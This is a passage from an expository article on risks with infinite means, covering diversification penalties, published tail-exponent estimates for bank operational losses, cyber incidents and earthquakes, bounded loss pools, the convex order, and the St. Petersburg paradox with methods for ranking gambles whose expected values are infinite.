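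Dependence can also reduce the penalty. In *Asymptotic Diversification of Value-at-Risk with Heterogeneous Tails* (2026), the penalty for combining three losses with α = 1.6 approaches zero as their extremes become more closely linked. In the limit everyone suffers the same loss, so sharing it changes nothing. The penalty also vanishes far out in the tail if a portfolio contains one infinite-mean risk and the others are negligible by comparison.

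### Which real losses have exponents this low?

Chen and Wang collect published estimates of tail exponents from finance and insurance, and the table converts them to α. The last column applies the n^(2 − α) formula to a pool of ten independent losses.

| Losses | Estimated α | Chance of an extreme share, relative to no pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Operational losses of banks, eight business lines | 1.7 to 2.2 | 2.0 to 0.6 |
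| Cyber incidents | 1.6 to 1.7 | 2.5 to 2.0 |
| Nuclear power accidents | 1.6 to 1.7 | 2.5 to 2.0 |
| Earthquakes | 1.6 to 2.5 | 2.5 to 0.3 |
| Some wind catastrophes | about 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Detected fraud in firms | 1.65 | 2.2 |
| Marine claims at a French insurer | about 1.9 | 1.3 |

Operational losses come from events such as fraud, system failures and human error. The bank estimates are from *The Modelling of Operational Risk*, Moscadelli's 2004 study of more than 47,000 losses that 89 banks reported to the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards. The estimated exponent was below 2 in six of the eight business lines, but significantly so in only two.

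The estimates for cyber incidents (by Eling and Wirfs, and by Eling and Schnell) and nuclear accidents (by Hofert and Wüthrich) are further from 2, but estimates this low don't prove that the mean is infinite, because the largest values of a broad lognormal can produce similar estimates. Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden derived the earthquake range, which extends on both sides of 2, from seismic theory. A pool of ten would make extreme shares two and a half times as likely at the low end of that range and a third as likely at the high end.

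Garzon Rozo, Crook and Moreira (2017) also note in *Modelling Operational Risk using Extreme Value and Skew t copulas* that public collections of bank data leave out losses below a reporting threshold, and that operational losses almost never fit a standard distribution over their whole range. The missing small losses matter less for the tail exponent, provided the fit starts well above that threshold.

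Small errors in the exponent can greatly change the capital charge for operational risk, which, as Garzon Rozo and colleagues note, depends on the 99.9th percentile of losses. For a single power-law loss, that percentile is about 19,000 x_min at α = 1.7 and 316 x_min at α = 2.2, a ratio of about 60.

Adding up the values at risk of separate business lines can also understate a bank's total risk, a problem Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin discuss in *Infinite-mean models and the LDA for operational risk*. For a bank with ten independent units, the sum is cautious at α = 2.2, where the 99.9th percentile of the total is about 0.7 times the sum. At α = 1.7, that percentile is about 2.7 times the sum.

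### Large enough pools and bounded losses

Real losses have an upper limit, so their mean is finite and a large enough pool does help. Suppose losses follow a power law with α = 1.7 but never exceed a million x_min, and a member can afford 1,000 x_min.

| Members | Approximate chance that a member's share exceeds 1,000 x_min |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 2.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | practically zero |

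In a pool of a hundred, one loss of 100,000 x_min makes everyone's share unaffordable. In a pool of more than a thousand, no single loss can do this, because it would have to exceed the maximum of a million x_min. As the pool grows further, the share settles near the bounded mean, about 145 x_min.

Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden studied this problem in insurance markets. Insurers who would all benefit from one very large pool may have no reason to form a small one, because a small pool makes each of them worse off. Chen and Wang cite this work for the conclusion that insurers facing catastrophic losses may refuse to share them, or even leave the market.

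Pooling bounded risks helps only if the bound is low enough relative to the size of the pool. Ibragimov and Walden showed in 2007 that when symmetric stable risks with infinite mean are cut off at a high enough level, a diversified portfolio of them is still more spread out than a single risk.

### What does "risk" mean without a mean?

Côté and Wang (2026), in *On convex order and supermodular order without finite mean*, argue that the apparent paradox comes from the usual idea of risk as deviation from the mean. Economists formalise that idea with the convex order, in which X is below Y if the expected value of f(X) is at most that of f(Y) for every convex function f for which both expectations are defined. If X is below Y and both have finite means, the means are equal and Y is more spread out.

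Côté and Wang prove that diversification still lowers a portfolio in the convex order when the mean is infinite. The diversified portfolio deviates less from its mean, as it would if the mean were finite. But staying closer to an infinite mean implies larger losses, so someone facing such losses should want to be as far from the mean as possible.

This interpretation reconciles the two results, but pooled losses are still just as harmful because they exceed every level more often. Côté and Wang accept that most people would rank risks by stochastic dominance when it conflicts with the convex order. They also give an example in which the convex order loses its meaning. It places a Cauchy variable and its double each below the other, although the double is more spread out.

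### The St. Petersburg game as a decision problem

The St. Petersburg game, which pays 2^n dollars if the first head comes on flip n, raises a similar problem for gains. Its expected payoff is infinite, so if people should always choose the option with the highest expected value, a player should pay any price for a ticket. Yet three-quarters of tickets pay $4 or less, and Chen and Wang remark that few people would pay more than $20 for one. A one-in-a-million chance of receiving a ticket also has infinite expected value, so expected value can't rank the ticket above it.

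In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli answered that extra money matters less to people who already have a lot of it. If the usefulness, or utility, of money is its logarithm, the expected utility of the prize is 2 ln 2, the same as the utility of a guaranteed $4. By this rule, a person with no other money would value a ticket at $4, and a millionaire would pay about $21.

Chen and Wang point out that larger prizes bring the problem back. Suppose the game pays e^(2^n) dollars, so that the first four prizes are about $7, $55, $3,000 and $9 million. The logarithms of these prizes are the original St. Petersburg prizes, so the expected logarithmic utility is infinite.

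Any utility that can grow without limit is open to the same objection, so some people reply that utility must be bounded. This rules out an infinite expected utility, but it has odd consequences near the bound. Someone who already has 99% of the maximum utility would refuse any gamble with more than a 1% chance of losing everything, however large the prize. That may be sensible when the prize is money, but it is harder to accept when the prize is lives saved.

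Another reply is that no casino could pay the larger prizes. If a casino can pay at most 2^k dollars, and pays that amount for every longer run of flips, the expected prize is k + 1 dollars. A ticket would be worth $31 at a casino with about a billion dollars and $41 at one with about a trillion. But a player who pays $41 makes a profit in only one game out of 32 on average, and the limit doesn't explain why most people would refuse to play at that price. It also doesn't settle whether expected value is the right guide to the original game, which has no limit on prizes.

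William Feller's fee, which rises with the number of games, answers a different question, namely what a casino should charge for a long series.

Vincent uses the one-basket theorem to show that when two players split the winnings of two tickets equally, each is at least as likely to reach any given amount as a player with one ticket. For example, the chance of getting at least $3 rises from one half to three quarters. Sharing does not help every group, because the prizes come in jumps. When three players share three tickets equally, the chance of getting at least $8 each is 23.8%, compared with 25% for a single ticket. Unequal shares can fail even with two tickets. In an example by Chen, Lin and Wang, a player who holds 90% of one ticket and 10% of another gets more than $3.80 with probability 41%, compared with 50% for one whole ticket.

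### Comparing two infinite means

Options with infinite means can still be ranked if one dominates the other. A St. Petersburg ticket with an extra dollar added to every prize is better than an ordinary ticket, although both have infinite expected value. Options can also be compared by their medians or other quantiles, but different quantiles may give different rankings.

The average over only the worst outcomes can also stay finite when the mean is infinite, because the infinite mean comes entirely from the best outcomes. For gains with α = 1.8, Côté and Wang calculate the average result in the worst quarter of cases. It is 0.99 for someone with two independent gains and 0.39 for someone with two copies of the same gain.

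Chen and Wang propose a more general method, adapted from the "overtaking criterion" in the economics of growth. It subtracts one option from the other quantile by quantile and averages the differences, rather than subtracting one expected value from the other. This average can be finite even when both expected values are infinite. The method also works with utilities in place of money, which helps risk-averse people choose between losses that both have an expected utility of minus infinity.

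Suppose a game is the same as the ordinary St. Petersburg game, except that it pays nothing instead of $2 if it ends on the first flip and $5 instead of $4 if it ends on the second. Neither game dominates the other, but the ordinary game is $2 better in half of all cases and $1 worse in a quarter, so it is worth 75 cents more.

The criterion gives no answer when the cumulative difference between two gambles has no limit. This happens when a St. Petersburg ticket is compared with a prize that follows a continuous power law with α = 2 and a minimum of 1/ln 2, or about $1.44. Their quantiles cross infinitely often, and as the comparison includes ever rarer prizes, the ticket's cumulative advantage keeps moving between zero and about 9 cents.
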